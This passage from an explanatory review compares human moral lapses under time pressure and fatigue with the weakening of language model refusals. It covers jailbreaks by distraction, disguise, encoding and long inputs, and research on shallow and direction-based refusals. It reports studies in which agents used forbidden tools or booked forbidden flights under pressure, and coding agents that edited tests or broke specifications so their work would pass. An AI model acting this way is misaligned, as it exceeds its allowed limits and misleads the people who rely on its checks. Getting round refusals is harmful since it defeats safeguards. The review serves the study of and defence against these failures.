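- **The considerations favour honesty, and the person starts in the middle.** Here v = 0.5. Without pressure, a = 2 and z = 1, so P = 0.632/0.865, or 73%. With pressure, a = 1 and z = 0.5, so P = 0.393/0.632, or 62%.
- **The considerations favour cheating, but the person starts three quarters of the way towards honesty.** Here v = −0.5. Without pressure, a = 2 and z = 1.5, so P = 3.48/6.39, or about 54.5%. With pressure, a = 1 and z = 0.75, so P = 1.12/1.72, or 65%.

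The same pressure therefore lowers honesty in the first case and raises it in the second. In both, the considerations have less time to affect the choice, so the result moves closer to the initial leaning, which is 50% in the first case and 75% in the second. Whether honesty rises or falls depends only on the sign of v. If the second person had started in the middle, pressure would still have raised honesty, from 27% to 38%.

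The first case describes a moral lapse well. The person's own considerations favour honesty, and with more time the person would usually choose it, but under time pressure a short run of noise is enough to change the choice. In the second case, extra time makes people less honest, perhaps because they use it to find reasons for taking the money.

This could help explain the mixed findings on hurried cheating, since experiments may differ in how many people of each kind they include. If the two kinds were evenly mixed, a deadline would change many individual choices but leave the average the same.

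The model is also an alternative to the dual-process picture. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, a recent study of cooperation, treats the model's starting point as a person's intuitive bias and its drift rate as their deliberative preference. Both are parts of a single process, so a quick choice does not require a separate intuitive system.

### What would make this explanation testable?

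A model that allows honesty to rise, fall or stay the same explains very little if researchers choose v and z after seeing the results. They need to estimate v and z from choices made without time pressure, then predict what each person will do under time pressure.

Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, tested how time pressure affects generosity. They had 102 people make 200 choices each, such as whether to take 95 points and give someone else 18, or take 85 and give 21. People had two seconds for some choices, had to wait ten seconds before others, and had no time limit for the rest. Under time pressure, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish.

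The researchers estimated each person's starting point from choices made without a time limit. Of the 56 people who were more selfish under time pressure than after a delay, 40 had a starting point nearer the selfish limit. Of the 46 who were more generous under time pressure, 30 had one nearer the generous limit. The starting point correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 70 of the 102 people, compared with about 51 expected from guessing. A simpler rule based on people's ordinary generosity might do nearly as well. The effect of time pressure had a correlation of 0.46 in size with starting point and 0.39 with ordinary generosity.

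In one of their simulations, unlike in the worked cases, the starting point stays 0.25 from the middle when the limits move closer together, so the initial leaning becomes stronger relative to the limits. Suppose v is 0.2 towards generosity, a is 2 and z is 1.25, which gives a 71% chance of a generous choice. If pressure halves a but the starting point stays 0.25 above the middle, the chance rises to 79%. If pressure halves z as well, the chance falls to 67%. Researchers therefore have to say beforehand how pressure affects the starting point, because the two assumptions can give opposite predictions for the same person.

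Decision times provide another check. In the model, the average decision time is (aP − z)/v, and halving the limits cuts it to roughly a quarter in both worked cases. A deadline that barely shortens decisions therefore can't have reduced caution that much. This test requires separating the time people spend deciding from time spent reading, rolling a die or pressing a button.

Changes in attention would be harder to rule out. Chen and Krajbich suggest that a selfish starting point may arise because people first scan their own payoffs, which is close to what Teoh and Hutcherson observed. If so, the starting-point and attention explanations partly overlap. An experiment that controls what people see first would help separate a lasting personal leaning from the effect of seeing one payoff before the other.

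Most cheating experiments can't test the model, because a person who reports one die roll gives only one choice and one response time, too little to estimate v, z and a. Repeated rolls would supply more data, but people who lie many times may start planning how to look honest. A better task would keep changing how much a lie pays, so people have to make a new decision each time.

### Does effort weaken restraint or caution?

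The same model can help show how mental effort affects people. If effort weakens restraint, tired people should have particular trouble overriding an automatic response. If effort makes them less cautious, they should decide on less evidence for both easy and hard items.

*Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution* (Lin, Saunders and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four preregistered studies with 686 people. Everyone took part in two sessions, about a week apart. In one session they watched a wildlife video for five minutes, and in the other they kept separate counts of small and large squares for 5 to 20 minutes, depending on the study. The counting became harder whenever they answered correctly. In both sessions, they then did a Stroop task.

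The counting task clearly tired people, with an average fatigue rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 2.1 after the video. They also became less cautious. The estimated distance between the limits shrank by 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.22), with a Bayes factor of 29 in favour of an effect. The drift rate hardly changed, with a Bayes factor of about 17 against an effect, so tired people seem to have processed the colours about as well as before. They also had no more trouble than usual with words whose colour and meaning clashed, where a loss of restraint should have appeared.

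The evidence for reduced caution is weaker than the Bayes factor suggests. Only two of the four studies clearly showed it on their own. Lin and colleagues had also predicted a lower drift rate, which they did not find. Longer tasks did not have larger effects; the 5-minute task had the largest effect and the 15-minute task the smallest. In three of the studies, the counting task also lasted longer than the video, so the conditions differed in duration as well as effort.

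The effect was small in practice too. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.5%, and responses were about six thousandths of a second faster. This is far from the halved limits in the worked cases. If effort reduces caution about moral choices by a similar amount, it can't explain why the share of people who cheated doubled after six minutes of work in the experiments by Gino and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues think that people settled for less evidence because they cared less about the task and were unwilling to make an effort. A reward for accuracy could test this, because it should restore caution in people who have stopped caring but do much less for people who are short of time. However, naming colours involves no moral norm, so researchers would need a similar experiment with many separate chances to cheat to show whether tired people settle for less evidence about right and wrong.

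## Why do distraction, disguise, unusual encodings and long inputs weaken a language model's refusals?

The three main explanations each have some support from experiments on models' internal workings. Safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the rest of a model's training, it mostly affects the first few words of a reply, and the internal signal that marks a request as harmful can weaken when unrelated text surrounds it. No single explanation covers all four kinds of jailbreak. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, because outsiders can inspect their internal workings. The newest commercial models refuse many more jailbreaks than earlier ones, but companies do not publish separate figures for each kind.

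Distraction surrounds the harmful request with other tasks. Some researchers compare this to cognitive overload in people. Disguise presents the request as part of something harmless. An unusual encoding puts the request in a form the model can read but people rarely write. A long-input jailbreak places the request inside a lot of other text.

### Does safety training cover too few kinds of text?

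Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways safety training fails. In "competing objectives", a model has learned both to follow harmless-looking instructions and to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak makes the two conflict. This fits distraction and disguise best. In "mismatched generalization", a model learns language from a much wider range of text than it learns refusal from, so it may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

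Languages with little text online are a good test of the second idea. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three open models the same kinds of requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages, but only 43.9% in six languages with little online text, such as Swahili and Yoruba. They refused about 10% of harmless requests in those six languages.

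The models might have lacked a usable signal of harm in these languages, or had one that didn't lead to a refusal. To find out which, the researchers used the long list of numbers a model computes as it reads a request. They averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a "direction". The further a new request lies along this direction, the higher its harmfulness score.

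A direction computed from the ten widely used languages also separated harmful from harmless requests in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 85% of the time. But in the six languages with little text, harmful requests had lower scores overall, so fewer of them reached the range where the models usually refuse.

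Aziz and colleagues then removed the direction while the models processed harmful requests in the widely used languages. Refusals fell to almost zero in one model and below 15% in the other two. Adding the direction in the six languages restored many refusals, though some requests still got through. This shows that the direction affects refusals, but adding it strongly enough could make a model refuse any request. A more selective version added the direction only when a small classifier judged the request harmful, and removed it otherwise. This widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

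*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) offers a different explanation, that models separate harmful from harmless requests poorly in many languages. Both explanations can be true if the separation is good enough for a classifier with an adjusted threshold but not for the model's own threshold. Ivanova (2026) adds in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that directions computed from the languages with the weakest safety behaviour do not reliably change refusals in any language, so the signal is not equally usable in every language.

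The evidence on unusual encodings is less tidy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, in ordinary text and in encoded form. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless ones:

| Model | Ordinary text | First encoding | Second encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
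| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 99% / 99% | 59% / 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 91% / 30% | 86% / 9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 93% / 48% | 44% / 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 91% / 63% | 100% / 100% (could not read it) |

The second encoding greatly weakened refusals in two models, as mismatched generalization predicts. The first hardly reduced refusals of harmful requests, but it made the models refuse many harmless ones. Llama treated harmful and harmless requests identically. In a test with only harmful requests, Llama would have looked like the safest of the four models.

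Encoded requests usually come with instructions that explain the encoding. When the researchers kept the instructions but left the request in ordinary text, two of the models still became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the instructions impaired them more than the encoding itself did. The researchers also tried to explain the results from the models' internal numbers but withdrew that analysis, so the training-coverage explanation for encodings rests on the models' behaviour and an analogy with languages.

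A change of form can weaken refusals even when nobody intends an attack. Some systems save computing time by converting a long text into a compact numerical form before the model processes it. According to *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), this substantially reduced refusals of harmful requests in several models, while refusals of harmless requests remained rare. Compression may also remove some of the information that makes a request recognisable as harmful, so the result does not prove that limited training coverage caused the drop.

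Refusals may transfer poorly because of how models learn them. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers trained models to give one fixed refusal, one fixed, unrelated sentence, or a natural safe reply suited to each request. Models learned the fixed refusal much as they learned the unrelated sentence, as a stock output that did not depend on the user's request. More varied safety training might avoid this.

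### Do refusals depend on the first few words?

A language model chooses each word in light of everything before it, including its own reply so far. After an apology, the likeliest continuation is a refusal, and after an enthusiastic start it is an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training exploits this shortcut. (Tokens are the pieces of text, usually a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes.)

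Researchers tested two models that had not yet had safety training. The models gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of requests on a standard test. When the researchers began each answer with the opening words of a refusal and let the model continue, the rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the wording.

Qi and colleagues also measured how much safety training changed models' predictions for each token of a harmful answer. The predictions changed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. As a causal test, they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-trained models, and the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

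Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn to stop partway through a harmful reply. People who write example replies don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In training that scores the model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it never learns to recover from one. Qi and colleagues therefore trained models on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made several kinds of jailbreak less effective.

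Later work found that deeper training helps only partly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 9B by supplying the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. On four tests, the ordinary version refused to continue at most about 1% of the time, while a version with the deeper training refused 47% to 61% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens.

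The same researchers found that the signal of harm was still present midway through a reply. They inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and a simple classifier reading the model's internal numbers at that point could tell harmful replies from harmless ones more than 99.5% of the time. This shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Letting the model continue from the marker gave better causal evidence, because it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training.

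Changing how models are trained can also make refusals depend less on a reply's opening words. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. The resulting models also resisted harmful requests better when someone else had written the start of the reply.

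In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, refusals seem to weaken at the first token of the reasoning. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three small reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. The two kinds had partly similar refusal signals while processing a harmful request, but the signal dropped sharply in the reasoning models at the first token they generated, which in most replies was a word such as "Okay" or "Alright".

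Forcing the reply to begin with a single safety-related word cut harmful answers from 49% to 20% in one model and from 37% to 4% in another. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) traced a drop in refusals to a small number of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text affects the next token. Switching those heads off made refusals more common.

These interventions show that the start of a reply matters, but jailbreaks also act before the reply begins. Yang and colleagues trained an artificial token to restore the refusal signal at the start of the reply. In one model, it cut harmful answers to plain requests from 37% to 2%, but it cut harmful answers to a set of jailbreaks only from 51% to 23%. They suggest that a jailbreak often changes whether the model registers a request as harmful. The shallow-refusal explanation therefore accounts well for jailbreaks that control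 how a reply begins, but it does not explain why burying or encoding a request would change the beginning.

The evidence from inside models is more tentative for disguise. *HARC* (2026) found that some layers of a model represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbreak might therefore suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal intact, but this is still a hypothesis. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured suppression in models trained to have several separate refusal signals. Jailbreaks weakened five of these signals by 10% to 58% but did not suppress all of them at once. Several of the signals could produce refusals by themselves, so a model with more than one may be harder to jailbreak.

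### Does a harmful request get lost in a long text?

The best evidence on long inputs comes from guard models, separate programs that label text as safe or unsafe for a chatbot. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid a harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations. On average, the guards caught 76% of the harmful passages when the whole input was about 250 words long and 25% when it was 32,000.

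A longer input has more words, and the harmful passage also makes up a smaller share of them. To separate these effects, the researchers filled other inputs entirely with copies of the harmful passage. Length alone lowered detection from 85% to 68%, compared with a drop of 51 percentage points when the added text was harmless. This control probably understates the effect of length, because a guard that misses one copy can still catch another.

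Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to a model's next output. In six guards, the weight on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value as the filler grew. The guards' margin for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank along with it. But the weights always add up to one, so extra text had to take some weight away. These measurements alone therefore don't show that lost attention caused the errors.

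Two interventions indicate that diluted attention is part of the reason guards miss harmful passages. Hiding the filler from the guards raised detection from 48% to 70%, while showing them an equal amount of filler instead of the harmful passage lowered it to 24%. Multiplying the attention that selected heads paid to the harmful passage by two, four and eight raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. Even the largest of these increases was less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler.

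This explanation led to a simple defence, which checks a long input in short pieces and flags the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. With settings adjusted to the length of the input, it raised the average detection rate from 65% to 81% on one set of long-input jailbreaks and from 74% to 100% on another. It needs more computation, and neither set contained harmless inputs, so these results don't show how often it raises false alarms.

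General language models have a weakness similar to that of guard models when asked to find harmful sentences. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), they missed more of these sentences as researchers added harmless ones and kept the number of harmful ones fixed. But a chatbot's refusals might not fail in the same way, because declining to act on a harmful sentence is a different task from finding one on instruction.

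The kind of filler matters as well as the amount. *LongSafety* (2025) paired 400 requests with random words, unrelated text or text related to the request, all of the same length. Four chat models gave the fewest safe replies with the related text, while random words and unrelated text had similar effects. Dilution can't explain this, because the request made up the same share of the input each time. Related text may make a harmful request look like a normal part of the task.

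Long inputs do not always reduce refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to AI agents (models that can use tools such as a search engine) and padded the inputs with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, GPT-5's stayed high, and Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper is inconsistent about the size of that fall, which is to about 10% in the abstract but only to half the original level in the results section.

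These changes are hard to interpret because the agents also became worse at harmless tasks. Grok 4 Fast scored zero on harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so it could hardly have done well on the harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may reflect confusion rather than caution, and Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge that something other than safety training might have triggered such refusals.

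### How well do current models resist jailbreaks?

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI does not isolate the effect of the training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further tests on Astra without the classifiers that normally screen its traffic. Attacker models wrote a fixed set of jailbreaks designed to work on earlier models, which makes Astra's improvement over those models look larger. But half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra's high refusal rates probably do not just reflect familiar attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is more robust over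 longer interactions. OpenAI groups the fixed tests by subject (biology, violence and cybersecurity), so they do not show how Astra handles distraction, disguise, encodings or long inputs separately.

Progress on refusals can be lost in a later model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test using requests for help evading biological screening. With the system's biological classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, as did versions with the full production safeguards. The test covered harmful requests in general, so it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, but it shows how much refusals can depend on the classifiers.

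Classifiers are also central to Anthropic's defences. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to stronger ones. The classifiers assess each reply together with the conversation that led to it, so disguising the request may not be enough if the reply is plainly harmful. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no single jailbreak got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would, though some may have worked on fewer questions. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

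Anthropic said in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It had set the classifiers cautiously, so they also blocked some harmless uses. Fable 5.2 replaced this model in November.

### Why can't success rates from different papers be compared?

Studies use different tests for whether a jailbreak has worked. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the language model they used as a yes/no judge marked 61% to 70% of replies to plain, harmless requests as successful jailbreaks. They therefore reported only refusal rates, which they measured with a separate judge. In some of their tests, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues checked replies for typical refusal phrases, which can miss a refusal in unusual words.

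The model's refusal rate without the jailbreak matters just as much. Mistral 7B refused only 38% of harmful requests in ordinary text, so a jailbreak that had no effect could still appear to succeed 62% of the time. A useful test compares the same model's replies to the same requests with and without the jailbreak, and includes harmless requests in the same form. The write-up should also state whether any classifiers were running.

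A model that refuses most attempts can still be likely to fail when someone tries repeatedly. If it refuses 91.5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of five will succeed 36% of the time, and at least one of twenty 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since people adjust them after each refusal. OpenAI's harder tests allow for this by letting the attacker adapt over a conversation and counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

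## Do these jailbreaks resemble human lapses under load?

Some of these jailbreaks resemble a person failing to notice something, but there is little evidence that any of them resembles a loss of self-control. The best evidence for overload comes from harmful requests in hard-to-read images, but a delay in recognising the words could explain those results just as well. AI agents most closely match the hurried seminary students in tests without a jailbreak, where they receive messages about a deadline and then break a rule they can state.

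### The overload hypothesis

Someone holding eight letters in memory has less room for other thoughts. Some researchers think a demanding input affects a language model similarly, because working out what the request says competes with judging whether it is harmful. Song, Han and colleagues (2026) call this the "Cognitive Overload" hypothesis in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, and compare it to a pun that people have to sound out before they get the joke.

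Researchers turned 770 harmful requests, each with a role-play framing, into images of text at nine resolutions and showed them to ten models that can read images. At the lowest resolutions, the models could not read the text, so they hardly ever gave a harmful answer. At the highest, they complied about as often as they did with ordinary text. In between, they could still read most of the words but complied much more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the requests as ordinary text but with 43% at the resolution where it complied most often, and it could still transcribe 92% of the characters at that resolution. For one Qwen3-VL model, the compliance rate rose from 31% to 67%.

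Song and colleagues then told the models to transcribe the text, assess whether it was harmful, and only then answer or refuse. The Qwen model's compliance fell from 67% to 4%. Three models given the same instructions refused none of 300 harmless document-reading tasks, so they were not simply refusing everything.

This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because the instructions not only separated reading from judging but also told the model to look for harm and refuse if it found any. With clear images and no such instructions, the Qwen model complied with 35% of the requests. Making the text easier to read should therefore have lowered the rate to about 35%, and the reminder to check for harm probably accounts for much of the remaining drop to 4%. A cleaner test would ask for a transcription without mentioning safety.

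Another of their experiments also fits the hypothesis poorly. The researchers added blank space to the blurry images until the model had about eight times as many image tokens to process, which greatly increased the computation. Compliance stayed at 69%. They conclude that the difficulty of the text matters and the amount of computation does not. If the problem were a shortage of capacity, the extra computation might have lowered compliance, unless the model cannot use the blank areas to make up the shortage.

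Their measurements inside one model suggest a simpler explanation that doesn't require any competition for capacity. A model processes each token in a series of layers, and with blurry images the signs of harm appeared only in the later ones. If the model recognises the words late, it will also recognise the harm late, perhaps too late to trigger a refusal.

The effect was also much smaller without the role-play framing. Two models then complied with 9% and 12% of the blurry requests, compared with 3% to 4% of the clear ones.

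Other evidence for overload is weaker. In *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that a small reasoning model refused 4% of harmful requests in high-load prompts and 22% in low-load ones. However, the model rarely refused in either condition, and the prompts differed in more than load.

### Does the model recognise the harm when asked separately?

People who have had a moral lapse still accept the norm when asked about it. A similar check for a model is to ask for its judgement in a separate conversation. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies this check in 248 scenarios. In one, a hospital will receive a bonus that pays for three jobs if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes. The true average is 38. The model plays the employee who enters the number and whose job is one of the three. It also judges, separately,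 what that employee should do. A small open model, OLMo-3-7B, consistently judged that the employee should report 38 minutes but entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, more often than in matching scenarios without the pressure. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar gap between judgement and action, but the test detected no gap in three other models. One of these three, Tülu 3, is built on the same pretrained model as Llama-3.1, so the gap must depend on later training.

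A model acting against its own judgement is the nearest thing to a moral lapse in these studies. However, the models wrote out their reasoning before judging and gave only a single letter when acting, so part of the gap between judgement and action may be the difference between a considered answer and an immediate one. The pressure also came from incentives, loyalty and the like, with no second task to occupy the model.

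*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Every model refused direct requests to exceed a financial limit, but several exceeded the limit unasked when they had a target return to meet.

Whether these jailbreaks resemble human lapses under load depends on the type of jailbreak. The Qwen model refused nearly all of the blurry requests once it had transcribed and checked them, so it could recognise the harm. But the guard models missed most of the harmful passages in the longest inputs, so they hadn't recognised a harm that pressure could then make them ignore.

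### Does the effect grow with load when the meaning stays the same?

If load weakens refusals, a heavier load should weaken them more, as long as the request stays the same. The image experiment meets this condition best because the words were identical at every resolution. Compliance rose as the text became harder to read, until the models could no longer read it.

Other ways of making the text harder to read had uneven effects. In a separate comparison, blurring raised one model's compliance from 4% to 47%, while visual noise raised it only to about 10%. The researchers did not match these changes for difficulty, so the comparison cannot show whether difficulty explains the higher compliance.

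Evidence from other jailbreaks fits the prediction less well. Longer inputs and unusual encodings sometimes increased refusals, and the content of the added text mattered as well as its length.

A closer equivalent of a memory task would pair the same plain-text request with an unrelated task whose difficulty varies at random. It would also need harmless requests for comparison.

### Does more reasoning restore refusals?

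Researchers can vary how much a reasoning model writes before it answers. If an overloaded model lacks room for a safety judgement, more reasoning should help. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

More reasoning helped most when the right answer was unambiguous. In one test, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage meant to make them give a wrong answer. The share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened with instructions hidden in web pages. In a few cases, the attack worked less well with very little reasoning than with slightly more, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's more complicated instructions.

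The gains were smaller with ordinary harmful requests. An automated attacker that kept rewording its requests usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because answering may no longer break the rules once the attacker removes the signs of bad intent.

Forty human testers also looked for jailbreaks at five levels of reasoning. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Of the prompts that succeeded at other levels, 36% also worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. So more reasoning made jailbreaks harder to find but did not prevent them.

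In most cases, an attack also did not make the models reason for less time than usual. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Difficult inputs may both prolong reasoning and cause failures, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks work mainly by cutting deliberation short.

Later work partly supports this. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also benefit from more reasoning, but that more reasoning makes them less robust if it becomes accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust and the input resembles its training data. One would expect this if some jailbreaks work because the model does not recognise the request, since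 longer reasoning does little to help a model that has misjudged the request.

When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reasoned about what was at stake before acting, they broke the norm less often than after an equally long task with no moral content. Reblitz-Richardson then wrote scenarios in which following a written rule would harm someone who was not present, and reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule. Extra reasoning therefore seems to have strengthened that model's obedience to the stated rule, even when obeying it would cause harm.

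### How a model differs from a hurried person

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether the text is easy or hard, although long inputs add some because the model has more earlier text to take into account. A blurry sentence does not make it strain or use up a reserve. But it can run short of layers. If it needs most of them to make out the words, few remain for judging what the words mean. The two tasks would then compete for layers, but this would be nothing like a person's effort or fatigue. A model that reasons in writing can get more processing by writing more, so changing its reasoning time is a useful way to test whether it ran short.

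Models also do not tire from one conversation to the next. Each conversation starts from the same trained model, so nothing corresponds to ego depletion or to a nurse's fatigue at the end of a shift. Earlier text in a conversation can change later replies, but that influence ends when a new conversation starts.

Another difference is that someone is usually searching for a jailbreak. Each student met one man in one alley, seemingly by chance, whereas OpenAI's testers could keep changing their requests until something worked. If Darley and Batson had restaged the alley in 20 ways for each student and recorded a failure if he walked past the man even once, nearly every student would have failed. Their experiment estimates how often people fail in one situation, while a search for jailbreaks shows whether a failure exists and how hard it is to find. This difference matters less for the image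 experiment, which used a fixed set of requests.

### Agents with a deadline

Giving an agent a deadline resembles the seminary study more than disguising a harmful request does. The students who walked past the sick man had not been asked to ignore him. They were trying to do something else for someone who was waiting. An agent that has a deadline and a rule to follow is in a similar position, because the user wants the task finished and breaking the rule is only a way to finish it. In a disguised request, the harmful act is the task itself.

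However, a deadline does not normally reduce a model's time to think. *ABHBench* (2026), a test of moral choices based on a video game, replaces the game's countdowns with pauses because most models cannot respond within a few seconds. A model's deadline is usually just more text. The students' deadline was also only a remark, but stopping really would have made them later.

Urgent wording changes what models do. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that urgent prompts shortened nearly all models' answers. Accuracy hardly changed on two easier tests and rose for five of six models on a hard one, so shorter answers don't necessarily mean worse thinking. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had models negotiate under a real time limit. They reached the most deals when every turn included a reminder to act with urgency, fewer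 when every turn included a countdown, and fewest when they were told the limit only once. They seem to respond more to urgent language than to the time they have left.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure of this kind leads agents to break rules. Each agent had a safe tool and a harmful one for its task, both simulated. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent then received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages. Without these messages, twelve models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. With messages about time, the average was 46.4%, and individual models ranged from 13% for OpenAI's o3 to 82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced many of these, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

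When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether the tool was allowed, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time. They call their method a stress test, not a jailbreak, because the messages describe ordinary working conditions and are not adjusted to the agent's replies in order to trick it.

The deadline may not explain the whole increase. Runs without messages lasted at most 12 turns, while the others could last 156. An agent with an 18.6% chance of using the forbidden tool in each of three independent stretches would use it 46% of the time without any pressure. Extra turns are unlikely to explain everything, since Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.7% to 80.2%, and a 3.7% chance in each of thirteen independent stretches would produce a rate of only 39%. But the safe tool also kept failing, which gave the agents growing evidence that it would never work.

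Deadlines don't seem to have a special effect either. Messages about other subjects, such as money or the agent's possible replacement, produced averages between 43% and 49%. A control group that received neutral messages would show how much the pressure itself matters.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents goals that conflicted with their rules. In one example, an agent had to get someone to Tokyo by nine o'clock without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent booked a flight "as an exception." When the task had the same conflict but no urgent wording, the agent said no permitted route was available.

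In the tests, GPT-4o followed 71% of its constraints under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, while its rate of reaching the goal rose from 61% to 69%. This resembles a student who puts the appointment first. But the high-pressure tasks were often difficult or impossible to complete within the rules, so urgency was not the only difference.

Jiang and Tang also kept signs of urgency and failure away from the part of the agent that makes plans. The drop in rule-following shrank from 16.6 to 14.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 22.4 to 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of it remained in both models. When they asked GPT-4o to criticise its own plan, the drop was 18.0 points, up from 16.6. Without a margin of error, that difference of 1.4 points shows only that reflection brought no clear benefit, though Jiang and Tang conclude that it makes the problem worse.

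In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) looked for a machine equivalent of self-control in coding tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Agents could pass every test only by cheating, either by editing the tests or writing code that broke the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% to 86% of runs, while two Claude models never did. The pressure was repeated failure or a threat of shutdown, with no deadline. Its effect was no longer significant after the planned correction for multiple comparisons.

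With two more models added, there were 467 runs with cheating. In 97% of them, the agents recognised the conflict between the specification and the tests in their written reasoning, but only 34% described their approach as a hack or cheating. The cheating stopped in all 280 further runs when the instructions were changed to say that the specification took priority and that agents could leave the test failing and report the conflict. A person who has lost self-control would not usually regain it on learning which of two instructions comes first. Many of these agents probably treated passing the tests as the more important instruction.

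### Which jailbreaks resemble which lapses?

The table applies the three checks to each kind of jailbreak and, for comparison, to agents with a deadline:

| Case | Is the harm recognised in a separate check? | Does more load make it worse? | Does more reasoning help? | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual encoding or blurry image | Often, once the model has transcribed the text | Up to a point for images, mixed for encodings | Probably less for unfamiliar inputs | Seeing something but grasping it too late |
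| Long input | Often not | Usually for detecting harm, mixed for refusals | Yes on arithmetic, unclear for harmful requests | Overlooking something in a crowded scene |
| Disguise | Depends on what the disguise hides | Load is not the main difference | Little, if the intent is hidden | Being deceived |
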